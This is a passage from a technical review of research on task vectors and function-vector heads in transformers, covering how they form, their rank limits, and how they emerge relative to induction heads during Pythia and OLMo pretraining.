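$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\,y_{i+1}\big)+\ell\big(M([z,x_{\text{test}}];\tau_i),\,y_{\text{test}}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the network $M$'s usual error on a prompt $P_i$ with $i$ examples. The second term is its error when it receives only the placeholder and a new query, with the state $\tau_i$ from the $i$-th example inserted at a layer the researchers choose in advance. Training on this second error changes both the layers that produce $\tau_i$ and the layers that use it.

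In eight-layer networks, ordinary training left the vector nearly useless on all three problems. With the added loss, predictions from the vector nearly matched predictions from the full examples, as long as the researchers placed the vector in a middle or late layer, not the first. Accuracy with examples stayed about the same. An eight-layer network can evidently form a good task vector, but ordinary training doesn't produce one because the network can solve the problems without one.

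The trained vectors also made in-context learning somewhat more robust to unfamiliar prompts. Networks trained on linear regression did slightly better on a quadratic version when the vector sat in layer 5 or 7. On the modular problem, the gain was much larger when the task changed partway through the prompt. But networks with vectors did worse than ordinary ones when the researchers scaled up the weights and inputs of the linear problem. Mittal and colleagues had found no general benefit from forcing all information about the examples through a vector. One possible reason for the difference is that the Wisconsin networks can still use the examples directly when they are available. The added loss also gives the network extra queries to train on, which may account for some of the gain.

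The same loss also produced task vectors at separator tokens. In one test, an eight-layer network read text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an unobserved underlying state, with dashes inserted randomly. In another, it read strings from 100 small automata, with a marker before the last symbol of each string. In both tests, a vector from a single prompt worked better than in an ordinary network, and in-context learning was more robust to errors in the examples.

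### A separator that holds a mixture of examples

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* argues that separators can collect task information without any special training loss. Its main claim is that a task vector encodes a single example distilled from the ones in the prompt. The first version, in 2025, called this claim the Linear Combination Conjecture, and the version published in 2026 calls it *Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations*.

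The theory concerns regression with several outputs, $y_i = Wx_i$, where $W$ is a square matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. Each example takes up three tokens: input, arrow and output. Every token is a column of numbers whose top half holds inputs and whose bottom half holds outputs, and the arrow starts as zeros:

$$\text{input}=\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{arrow}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{output}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\y_i\end{pmatrix}$$

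The query comes last in the same form, with zeros where its output would be.

The network uses linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into positive weights summing to one. This makes it possible to write down what each layer computes. The Ohio State group also encodes every token's exact position and allows only certain blocks of the weight matrices to be nonzero.

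They then look for critical points of the loss, which are weight settings where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent would stop. Their theorem places critical points in a family of networks whose first layer can combine each $x_i$ with its $y_i$, enlarge whatever the arrows already hold, and write a weighted sum of the examples into each arrow. Later layers use the combined examples to improve an estimate of $W$ in steps that resemble gradient descent.

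The theorem alone does not show that training ends at a network that forms task vectors. A network with all its attention weights at zero belongs to the same family and also has zero gradient, but it has no task vectors and learns nothing from examples. The networks that the group trained are better evidence, because their weights closely matched the predicted structure, including the part that writes weighted sums into the arrows.

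### Why one vector acts like one example

With one layer of linear attention, the best estimate of $W$ from the examples is proportional to

$$\hat W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i^\top$$

Each term $y_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, so it sends every input to a multiple of the output $y_i$. The sum can have a higher rank because different examples contribute different outputs.

Suppose the arrow collects the examples with weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n$. Leaving out constant factors, it then holds two mixtures:

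$$\bar x=\sum_i\beta_i x_i,\qquad \bar y=\sum_i\beta_i y_i$$

Because $y_i=Wx_i$ for every example, $\bar y=W\bar x$, so the arrow contains a correct example of the task, though its input $\bar x$ may not appear in the prompt. When a researcher inserts the vector into a prompt that has only a query, the model has only this example to use. The estimate becomes $\hat W=\bar y\,\bar x^\top$, which makes every prediction a multiple of $\bar y$.

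For a task that swaps two numbers, with the examples $(1,0)\to(0,1)$ and $(0,1)\to(1,0)$, the sum over both examples gives exactly the right matrix. But a vector with equal weights holds only $\bar x=(1,1)$ and $\bar y=(1,1)$. This mixes the two answers, so the network can't match the right one to the query and predicts $(1,1)$ for both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

The loss of information comes from taking only one of the arrows. For a two-layer network under further restrictions, the Ohio State group prove that in the best solution the weights of the different arrows satisfy $\sum_j\beta_j\beta_j^\top=\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a constant and $I$ the identity matrix. The estimate from all the arrows together is then

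$$\sum_j\bar y_j\,\bar x_j^\top=\lambda\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

This is the original estimate multiplied by a constant. The full set of arrows contains the same information as the examples, so in the group's experiments with inputs of four numbers, prompts with arrows gave no better accuracy than prompts without them.

The paper argues that training fills the arrows, even if they otherwise add nothing, because they serve as backup copies. When training randomly deletes tokens, a network with filled arrows can still recover the lost examples. Many language models train without such deletions, but the paper suggests that position encodings and normalisation disturb the activations enough to have a similar effect. It does not test this separately.

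### Tests on language models

Because of the rank limit, a single vector should fail on almost every task that combines a mapping with its inverse, such as changing the case of a letter when some examples go from "a" to "A" and others from "B" to "b". If a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must lie on the same line, so $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$, which must equal 1, so $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. The only exceptions should therefore be copying, where $y=x$, and, in a loose sense, finding opposites, where $y=-x$.

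The Ohio State group tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. Each table cell gives accuracy with the examples in the prompt, followed by accuracy with only the vector.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
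| Present tense to gerund | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |

The letter task gives the clearest evidence, because the model solves the mixed version perfectly with examples. With the vector, it still produced the right letter, but whether the letter was upper or lower case was close to random. The vector worked better on the two predicted exceptions, reaching 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% with examples.

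The linear theory predicts the observed failures, but it also predicts failures that did not occur. A rank-one matrix sends every query to the same line, so it could not swap the two directions. It also could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless all the capital letters lay on one line. Yet accuracy with the vector was 91% on the forward task. The model must be getting the letter pairs from its own weights, with the vector selecting the operation, much as Todd and colleagues concluded about function vectors.

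That suggests a different explanation for the mixed tasks. The vector may encode "upper case" and "lower case" at once, without indicating which one the later layers should apply. Copying and antonyms could succeed because the model has already learned each as a single operation that works in both directions. Testing a reversible task that is equally familiar, but involves neither copying nor opposites, would distinguish this explanation from the rank limit.

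The inserted vector also matches a single example more closely in the linear network than in a language model. In the linear network, it performed about as well as one ordinary example. On Llama-13B, a vector from ten examples reached 85.2% on tasks about word forms, while one example gave 56.2% and three gave 84.0%. On factual knowledge, the vector and one example were almost level, at 68.8% and 69.5%. Perhaps a distilled example makes the task clearer than a randomly chosen one. The regression theory has no equivalent effect, because its examples contain no noise and are never ambiguous.

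The group also replaced each arrow in a prompt with a separate vector, which should avoid the rank limit. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on mixed tasks was 72.5%, up from 70.4% when only the last arrow was replaced. The change is in the predicted direction but small, and the test is weak because the four examples already give the model more than one pair to work from.

Independent evidence supports the idea that examples add up. When Wang and colleagues inserted their weighted sums of example vectors into prompts without examples, the sums kept most of the effect of the full function vectors in the open model Gemma-2-2B. On ordinary tasks, later examples also received more attention, as the Ohio State theory predicts for networks that attend only backwards. But these results fit a sum of task signals as well as a sum of input-output pairs, so they don't show that the vector works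 as an example.

A language model may also represent a task with several specific vectors instead of one. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, report evidence for this and take it as a sign that knowledge of the task is distributed. Even when no good vector can be extracted, the later layers may still be able to use one. Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, obtain better vectors by training them directly than by extracting them. Training vectors this way in the deep regression networks could show whether their later layers can follow a task vector, even if the examples never produce one there.

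### Why the two groups disagree about separators

The Wisconsin experiments found no task vector at a separator, while the Ohio State theory and trained networks have one at every arrow. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups studied different networks and used different criteria for a task vector.

| | Wisconsin experiments | Ohio State theory |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax, backwards only | Linear, in both directions |
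| Position encodings | None | Exact position of every token |
| Weights | Unrestricted | Only certain blocks can be nonzero |
| Separator at the start | A learned vector | Zeros |
| Performance expected of the vector | Close to that of all the examples | Equal to that of one example |

Position encodings are probably the most important architectural difference. In the Ohio State network, the arrow starts as zeros, so the first layer cannot match it to other tokens by content. The layer can only move information to the arrow by using the positions of the arrow and the examples, so without position encodings the arrow would still be empty after this layer. The Wisconsin networks start with a nonzero separator, so they can move information to it without position encodings, but they have to infer the order of the tokens from attention running only backwards. Each separator makes this harder by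 moving the input and output of an example further apart.

The direction of attention matters less, because the last arrow comes after all the examples in either case. The Ohio State group also extend their theory to backwards attention and still find weighted sums. The effects of softmax attention and unrestricted weights are harder to judge, because the theorem covers neither.

The two groups' tests could also give different results for the same vector. With six unknown weights, one example removes only about a sixth of a simple least-squares predictor's error, which would lower the Wisconsin baseline from 1.2 to about 1.0. So a vector that worked exactly as the Ohio State theory describes would look almost useless in the Wisconsin test. If the Wisconsin group averaged vectors over prompts, the averaged vector would look even worse, because the mixtures of random inputs would largely cancel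 out.

One could test the architectural explanation by training the three-layer Wisconsin network twice on prompts with separators, once with position encodings and once without. Comparing the vector with both a single example and the full prompt would show how much of the disagreement comes from the criterion.

### A proof that follows training

Finding a critical point does not show that gradient descent will reach it. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the training process for a network with one softmax attention layer, which adds its normalised output to the query.

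The data consists of artificial words built from perpendicular directions. Each task $k$ has a task direction $a_k$ and a detail direction $b_k$. A query is $0.1a_k\pm b_k$ and its answer is $a_k\pm b_k$ with the same sign, apart from some noise and unrelated meanings. Adding $a_k$ to a query almost gives the answer, so the network solves the problem if its attention layer supplies only $a_k$.

Whether training produces a compact task vector depends on the training data. Bu and colleagues first consider question-and-answer sentences, which contain filler words, one word that carries $a_k$, and the query. They prove that gradient descent on these sentences produces an attention output that points almost entirely along $a_k$. The network can reach arbitrarily low error, even on prompts made of word pairs, a format absent from its training data.

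If the network trains on prompts of word pairs instead, its attention output contains both $a_k$ and $b_k$, and its error stops falling, at about 0.2 in a simulation. The words in the examples have their own detail directions, and gradient descent strengthens the path that carries those details to the answer, even though they can be wrong for the query. In the question-and-answer sentences, the words before the query contain no such details, so the path never develops.

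The proof also shows that, early in training on question-and-answer sentences, the part of the network that passes on the task direction grows at a roughly steady rate. It can begin to learn before attention to the word that carries the task has developed. That attention starts slowly and then accelerates, presumably because it helps only once the network can pass on the information from that word.

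Bu and colleagues limit their claims to factual recall with one-word answers, and their data already has the geometry that makes adding a task vector work. Training on example pairs isn't always harmful either, since the three-layer Wisconsin network trained only on such pairs and still formed a usable vector. The proof still shows that a network can learn a clean task vector from text without worked examples, as long as something else in the sentence names the task.

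## When function-vector heads appear in the pretraining of language models

Language models develop FV heads even though most pretraining text does not present tasks as lists of worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that FV heads in the Pythia models took about sixteen times as many training steps to appear as induction heads did, and that many FV heads had scored highly on induction before their FV scores rose. They suggest that models learn induction first and that this helps them develop FV heads, though their measurements also fit other explanations.

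### Two dates in the Pythia models

Yin and Steinhardt scored the attention heads of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. They report the same pattern in all seven. The average induction score of the top 2% of heads rose sharply at around step 1,000, then levelled off or fell slightly. The average function-vector score of the top 2% began to rise at around step 16,000 and was still rising when training ended.

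Each step of Pythia's training covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, which gives these dates:

| | Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads appear | about 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.7% |
| FV heads appear | about 16,000 | 34 billion | 11% |
| Training ends | 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

The dates are rough because there are only eight checkpoints, so a rise first seen at one checkpoint may have begun at any time since the previous one. Re-selecting the top heads at each checkpoint can't easily explain the delay, since it would make FV heads seem to appear earlier.

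We also can't tell from the agreement between seven models whether FV heads would appear after 34 billion tokens in a model trained differently, because all seven had the same training data, batch size and context length. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several other kinds of head also emerge at similar points in Pythia models of different sizes, including heads that copy names and heads that produce the next item in a series, such as the days of the week. The shared timing may therefore be due more to the Pythia training set-up than to anything specific to FV heads.

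Two of the seven models are doubtful cases. FV scores in the 70-million-parameter model are very low even at the end of training, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop FV heads. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding the function vector to shuffled prompts did not restore accuracy, so the rise in that model's FV scores doesn't mark when a working function vector appeared.

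### The earlier date

Other studies support the date for induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes and context lengths, and also analysed Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found that the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form is approximately

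$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is when the induction score starts to climb, so it fits a score that is clearly high by step 1,000.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) further narrows down when induction heads form in Pythia 1B. It measures how much attention a head gives to the token that an induction head should attend to, relative to other tokens. For the head that ended up as the strongest induction head, this ratio was about 4 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. In a separate measurement at step 1,000, the best head in the model had already reached 125. Strong induction heads therefore seem to have formed between steps 512 and 1,000.

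According to the formula, halving the batch size makes induction heads appear after about 29% more steps but about 35% fewer tokens. So the step or token count at which they appear in one model family doesn't carry over directly to another. The timing of FV heads may also depend on the training settings, but we can't tell how from the Pythia models because their settings never vary.

### Whether FV heads really form so late

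Because of the floor effect, the rise at step 16,000 could partly reflect when the models learned the tasks, and the heads may have formed earlier. Yin and Steinhardt do not test for this, so the size of the effect can only be inferred.

The accuracy curve is evidence against the simplest version of the idea. Few-shot accuracy begins to improve at about the same time as induction heads appear, so the models could answer some queries long before step 16,000, and FV scores could have risen on those queries.

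But an average over 37 tasks could hide such a rise. Suppose that at step 4,000 a model can do four of the tasks. Patching in one head's average output raises the probability of the right answer by 0.05 on each of those four and has no effect on the other 33, so the head's average FV score is about 0.005. If the model later learns the other tasks and the head has the same effect on all of them, its score rises roughly ninefold, to 0.05, even though its effect on the original four tasks never changed. Part of the slow climb after step 16,000 could have the same cause.

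The early gains in accuracy could also come from tasks that need no function vector. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 tasks, four of which test whether the model can track which items in the prompt belong together. Simple copying can also raise accuracy on classification tasks, because the possible answers already appear in the examples. The models may have improved on tasks like these before they had the facts and vocabulary for many of the others.

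A floor effect therefore probably explains the near-zero FV scores in the first thousand steps, and it may explain some of the delay after that. One could test this by tracking a model's FV scores only on tasks it can already do at step 4,000. If the scores stayed near zero until step 16,000, the heads really would have formed late.

Xu gives an example of a head whose output changed well before the score for its eventual function did. Xu measured the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across prompts. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, at which point the head still did not favour the token that an induction head should attend to. A high ratio doesn't indicate what a head will go on to do, so it can't identify future FV heads, but the example shows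 that a head can change a lot while its score stays flat.

### The gradual rise in OLMo-7B

Han and colleagues measured task decodability, which avoids the floor effect, at checkpoints of OLMo-7B on their part-of-speech and bitwise-arithmetic tasks. They gave the model four examples per prompt and measured few-shot accuracy on 1,000 test prompts per task. Decodability and accuracy rose together gradually, whereas in the small regression network both had changed in abrupt steps.

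The curves for OLMo-7B show no sign that decodability rose well before task performance, as it would have if the model had learned to tell these tasks apart long before it could do them. So there is little reason to think that the model had a good encoding of these tasks for much of pretraining but couldn't use it.

This doesn't settle the question about Pythia, because bitwise arithmetic is quite unlike naming capitals. Decodability is also measured from the whole hidden state, so it can't show which heads supplied the information.

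The curves may be smooth partly because they average over tasks. Han and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the many different tasks that a language model learns at once. If the model learned each of their twelve tasks suddenly, but at different times, the average would still climb gradually. Curves for single tasks at closely spaced checkpoints would show whether language models learn tasks in jumps, as the regression network did.

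It is also hard to tell from the OLMo-7B curves whether task encoding begins before or after induction heads form, because the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, which Aoyama and colleagues think is probably too late to observe the change. In the smaller OLMo 1B, Xu finds that strong induction heads appear between 2 and 23 billion tokens, depending on how many the criterion requires. Early checkpoints might therefore capture the later part of the process.

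### Heads that gain induction and then lose it

To trace individual heads, Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% by final FV score and the top 2% by final induction score. This gave roughly 60 heads of each kind across the seven models.

Many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores early in training. These scores rose at about the same time as those of the eventual induction heads and reached similar levels, then gradually fell as the heads' FV scores rose. The eventual induction heads had low FV scores throughout. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that many FV heads evolve from induction heads and that the reverse doesn't happen.

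They do not say how many heads followed this path. They write "many" in the text but "some" in their summary of findings. Other FV heads had low induction scores throughout training.

Heads are sorted by their final scores, so a head that scores highly on induction at step 1,000 and on FV at the end counts as an FV head. The statement that no induction head develops a high FV score therefore applies only to heads that finish as induction heads. The one-way pattern is that no head went from a high FV score to a high induction score.

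There was little opportunity for an FV head to become an induction head. Hardly any head had a high FV score before step 16,000, and by then the average induction score had stopped rising. A head could still have switched later. Xu found one in Pythia 1B that showed no induction at first but became a strong induction head by the end. But if few heads become induction heads late in training, it isn't surprising that none of them had been FV heads first.

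Sorting heads by their final scores also shows only how many FV heads began with high induction scores, not how many early induction heads became FV heads. Suppose a model has 40 strong induction heads at step 1,000 and 20 FV heads at the end of training, with ten heads in both groups. Half of the FV heads were early induction heads, but only a quarter of the early induction heads became FV heads.

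In this example, an early induction head has a 25% chance of becoming an FV head, compared with about 1% for any other head. That would be a strong link, but part of it could be due to location, since FV heads sit only slightly deeper than induction heads. Comparing heads within the same layer would show how much of the link remains.

Xu scored every head at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that routes each token through only some of its parameters. In each model, of all the heads that were either among the first to pass the test for induction or passed it at the end of training, only about a third were in both groups.

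In Pythia 1B, three heads that lost their induction pattern became attention sinks, attending heavily to the first token whatever the text contained. Removing these three heads lowered accuracy on a copying test by about 10 percentage points early in training but had no clear effect at the end. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads instead came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. When Xu removed one of these two at the end of training, accuracy on the copying test still fell by 3 percentage points, so the head still contributed to copying.

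Xu did not measure FV scores, so some of these heads could be FV heads too. The two studies may also have examined different training runs of Pythia 1B, since Yin and Steinhardt used the version trained on text with duplicates removed. Still, heads evidently lose induction for several reasons, so a head that loses it isn't necessarily turning into an FV head.

### A precursor or one of several jobs

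Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the heads that change. The first is that induction gives the model a simple way to use its context, and the model builds on it to develop FV heads, which work better and gradually replace it. The second is that these heads perform several functions at once, so an FV head still performs induction, but its induction score falls because its attention now serves other purposes as well.

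The format of few-shot prompts suggests how an induction head could develop into an FV head. In "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", the last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows come just before "Paris" and "Tokyo", so an induction head at the last arrow attends to those two words and promotes them as answers. Both answers are wrong, but an FV head can use the same two words to identify the task. An attention head has separate weights for where it attends and what it writes, so training could keep the attention pattern and change only the output, from the words themselves to a signal for "capital of".

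This explanation is a conjecture based on how the heads work, and it can't be complete. The induction score measures only attention, so it would stay high if only the output changed. The score falls, so the attention pattern must change too, at least on the repeated random tokens used to compute the score.

The order of events fits the precursor explanation, as does the slightly deeper position of FV heads, if greater depth means a more complex computation. But the order is weak evidence, because models learn much between steps 1,000 and 16,000, and most of what they learn early is not a precursor of FV heads. The FV heads that never had high induction scores are evidence against the explanation, because they suggest that a head can learn the FV mechanism without first performing induction. Induction could still be necessary for the model as a whole, for example if FV heads learn to use information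 that induction heads in earlier layers provide.

The main evidence that FV heads do several jobs is that they still have relatively high induction scores at the end of training. In most of the twelve models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, these scores are around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads. But most heads hardly perform induction at all, so a head can rank this high with a low score.

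Yin and Steinhardt's removal experiments don't rule out heads that perform both the induction and FV functions. They object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. Such heads should matter less if the mechanism depended on combining the two functions. But they excluded only heads in the top 2% for induction, so a head at the 95th percentile still counted as having no significant induction score. In seven of the twelve models, none of the top FV heads was in that 2%, so none was excluded.

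A third possibility is that induction scores fall because attention sinks spread. In Pythia 1B, Xu classified 11% of heads as attention sinks after 6 billion tokens, 46% after 80 billion and 58% at the end of training. FV heads appear during this increase, at about 34 billion tokens. A head might attend to the first token on random text but still attend to the example answers in a few-shot prompt. Its induction score would then fall even if its behaviour on real tasks changed little. Measuring the head's attention from the prompt's last arrow to the earlier answers at each checkpoint would test this.

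In the abstract of the version of the study published in July 2025, Yin and Steinhardt make the same claims as in the February preprint and still describe the role of induction as speculation. They write in their summary for general readers that induction heads "may be a stepping stone" to FV heads.

### Induction over roles instead of tokens

FV heads may be a more abstract kind of induction head. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B short sequences that followed one of two rules. Under the ABA rule the third item repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp", and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. Each example used different random words. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

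An ordinary induction head can't solve this problem by copying a word from an earlier example, since the right answer doesn't appear there. To find the heads that do solve it, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts in which the same word played different roles. Their results point to three steps. Heads in early layers mark each word's role, A or B. Heads in middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word with that role in the current sequence.

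Yang and colleagues call the heads in the middle layers symbolic induction heads, because they continue patterns of roles the way ordinary induction heads continue patterns of tokens. Across the model's heads, symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.82 with FV scores, but at only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same heads, and that their outputs are function vectors.

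The high correlation is partly expected, because Yang and colleagues calculated the FV scores on the same two rules and both scores measure how patching a head changes the answer. A head that carries the information about which rule applies should score high on both. Testing whether the heads that carry "capital of" or "past tense" also work by predicting roles would require the same comparison on those tasks.

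If they do, this would help explain how heads in Pythia change during training. A head might first learn to match tokens and later learn to match roles. Its induction score would then fall, because the random text used to measure that score has repeated tokens but no roles of this kind. But the evidence comes from a finished model. It shows that largely different heads perform ordinary and symbolic induction by the end of training, but not whether some of those heads once did both.

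### Blocking induction during training

Yin and Steinhardt propose testing whether FV heads depend on induction by removing induction heads during training and observing whether FV heads still form. If FV heads formed at the usual point in training, induction would not be a necessary precursor.

If FV heads failed to form, the result would be harder to interpret, because both explanations could predict it. The model might need induction to develop FV heads, as in the precursor explanation, or FV heads might need induction to work, as in a strong version of the several-jobs explanation. Blocking induction at different times could distinguish the two. One model would train without induction until step 16,000, and another would lose it only after FV heads had formed. The late block should also lower FV scores if induction is a working part of the FV mechanism, but it should do little harm if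 induction is only a precursor.

Blocking induction heads by penalizing their attention pattern would stop heads from attending from the last arrow to "Paris" and "Tokyo", which FV heads may also need to do. A better intervention would discourage copying without penalizing attention to the example answers.

The right training data might prevent induction heads from forming. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English and trained small two-layer models on it. They varied how often a token reappeared and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When the following token matched only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared. A list of countries and capitals, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo", has a similar property, since the arrow keeps reappearing but a different word follows it each time.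 Training a model on many such lists may therefore do little to teach it copying.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples most influenced particular attention heads, including induction heads, in Pythia models. Removing or adding a small fraction of those samples changed how the heads emerged, while doing the same with random samples had no effect. Repetitive text with a regular structure, such as LaTeX and XML, was especially influential. Altering the formation of induction heads in this way also changed the models' in-context learning.

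FV scores from such altered models would help test the precursor explanation, but structured text may also train FV heads directly, since a table in XML often repeats one relation over many different entries. Removing that text could then weaken both induction heads and FV heads even if neither depends on the other. A control could keep the training data unchanged and block only the copying output of the induction heads. If FV heads still failed to form, missing text could not be the cause.

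## Whether task vectors explain the growth of in-context learning

In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy starts to rise as the induction heads appear, well before FV scores rise. In fully trained models, few-shot accuracy depends mostly on the FV heads. These findings are compatible because they describe different stages of training. It is less clear how much of the improvement between those stages comes from task vectors.

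### Removing heads from trained models

The evidence about trained models comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who removed heads from twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: the seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over prompts from many tasks. A head that signals "capital of" on some prompts and "past tense" on others then produces the same mixture on every prompt, so later layers can't use it to identify the task. Replacing the output with zeros, or with the output of a random other head, led to the same conclusions.

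They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting with those with the highest scores, and compared the effect with removing random heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. Eleven of these tasks came from Todd's collection of 37. They used the other 26 only to compute FV scores, so that they would not choose heads and test them on the same tasks.

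Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads did. As more heads were removed, the effect of removing induction heads approached that of removing FV heads.

Overlap between the two groups could explain this, since FV heads also tend to have high induction scores. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the top 10% of heads by induction score takes out about 102 heads, which could easily include many of the model's 20 or so FV heads. Some of the damage attributed to losing induction heads would then come from losing FV heads.

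Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by FV score, and when they removed FV heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced it greatly, and the difference between the two effects again grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

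The smallest model is weak evidence for the trend, though, because its FV scores are very low and the exclusion protects only one of its heads. The trend among the larger models is better evidence. Stronger individual heads can't easily explain it, because FV scores don't rise consistently with model size. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the highest scores, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest this may be because these two models have unusually wide heads for their size.

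The comparison also favours FV heads because the FV score selects heads by how much they change the answers to few-shot prompts, which is close to what the removal experiment measures. The induction score selects heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing doesn't remove this advantage, because the prompts have the same format in both. A fairer comparison would select induction heads by their causal effect too, for example on a copying test. This problem has less effect on the finding that removing induction heads does no more damage than removing random heads, since random heads have no such advantage.

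Removal can also underestimate what a head does, because other heads may compensate for its loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that a later layer might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one alone. Removing up to a fifth of the heads together makes such compensation harder, but the remaining heads could still compensate.

### How accuracy can rise before FV heads appear

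Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads contribute to the first rise in accuracy and that FV heads produce later improvements. If so, a head could matter a great deal at step 4,000 and very little at step 143,000. But they removed heads only from finished models, so this explanation is untested for early training.

Another possibility is that the heads that end up as FV heads were already important early on, when many of them had high induction scores. They could have raised accuracy by induction at first and by the FV mechanism later, while the heads that remained induction heads may never have contributed much. The invented accuracies below show how both accounts could lead to the same result at the end of training. The rows group heads by their final scores.

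| | Step 4,000, if different heads take over | Step 4,000, if the same heads matter throughout | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Eventual induction heads removed | 8% | 18% | 66% |
| Eventual FV heads removed | 18% | 8% | 25% |

Removing heads from the saved Pythia checkpoints would distinguish these cases without retraining. It would also help to remove the heads that score highest at each checkpoint. Xu found that many early induction heads lose their induction pattern, so some of the heads that cause the early rise might belong to neither group by the end.

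The early improvement may also be a different kind of in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier proposal to divide in-context learning into recognising the set of possible labels and learning which label goes with which text. Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative". A model that ignores the pattern of the prompt might continue with any word and score close to zero. If it learns only to repeat one of the two labels, its accuracy jumps to about 50%. An induction head could cause this jump by copying a label, even if the model still can't tell a positive review from a negative one.

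Even after FV heads appear, further gains in accuracy may have another cause. Suppose a model at step 40,000 has heads that reliably signal "capital of", but it has learned the capitals of only 60 out of 200 countries. By the end of training it has learned 180, and its few-shot accuracy has risen from 30% to 90%. The heads have not changed, so the improvement came from learning more capitals, even though removing the heads at either point would ruin the model's accuracy.

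Yin and Steinhardt show that few-shot accuracy in finished models depends on FV heads. To find out how much these heads contribute to the growth of few-shot accuracy during training, researchers would need to control for the facts the model has learned. They could prompt each checkpoint with unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Peru is", and then measure few-shot accuracy only on the countries whose capitals it completes correctly. If accuracy on those countries rose along with FV scores, that would be much better evidence that FV heads drive the growth.

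### Why another measure favours induction heads

Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion about induction heads partly because they measured something else. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a model's in-context learning is how much better it predicts late tokens of a text than early ones. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and compute it as

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

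where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the model's average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. A lower loss means a better prediction, so a larger $\Delta$ means that the model benefits more from the additional text. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the losses in the opposite order, but the measure is otherwise the same.

Yin and Steinhardt averaged the token-loss difference over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and repeated the removal experiment with exclusions. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now had a larger effect than removing FV heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no noticeably larger effect than removing random heads.

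The reversal makes sense because a typical text contains more to copy by its 500th token than by its 50th. An article about Marie Curie, for example, repeats her name, the names of her colleagues and many technical terms, and an induction head can use all of the earlier text to predict these repetitions.

A function vector may contribute less over the same stretch. Ordinary text rarely consists of examples of a hidden task. Ten short word pairs take up only about 50 tokens, so by the 50th token a model may have already learned what it can about the task from ten examples. The function vector would then lower $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ by similar amounts, leaving the difference almost unchanged.

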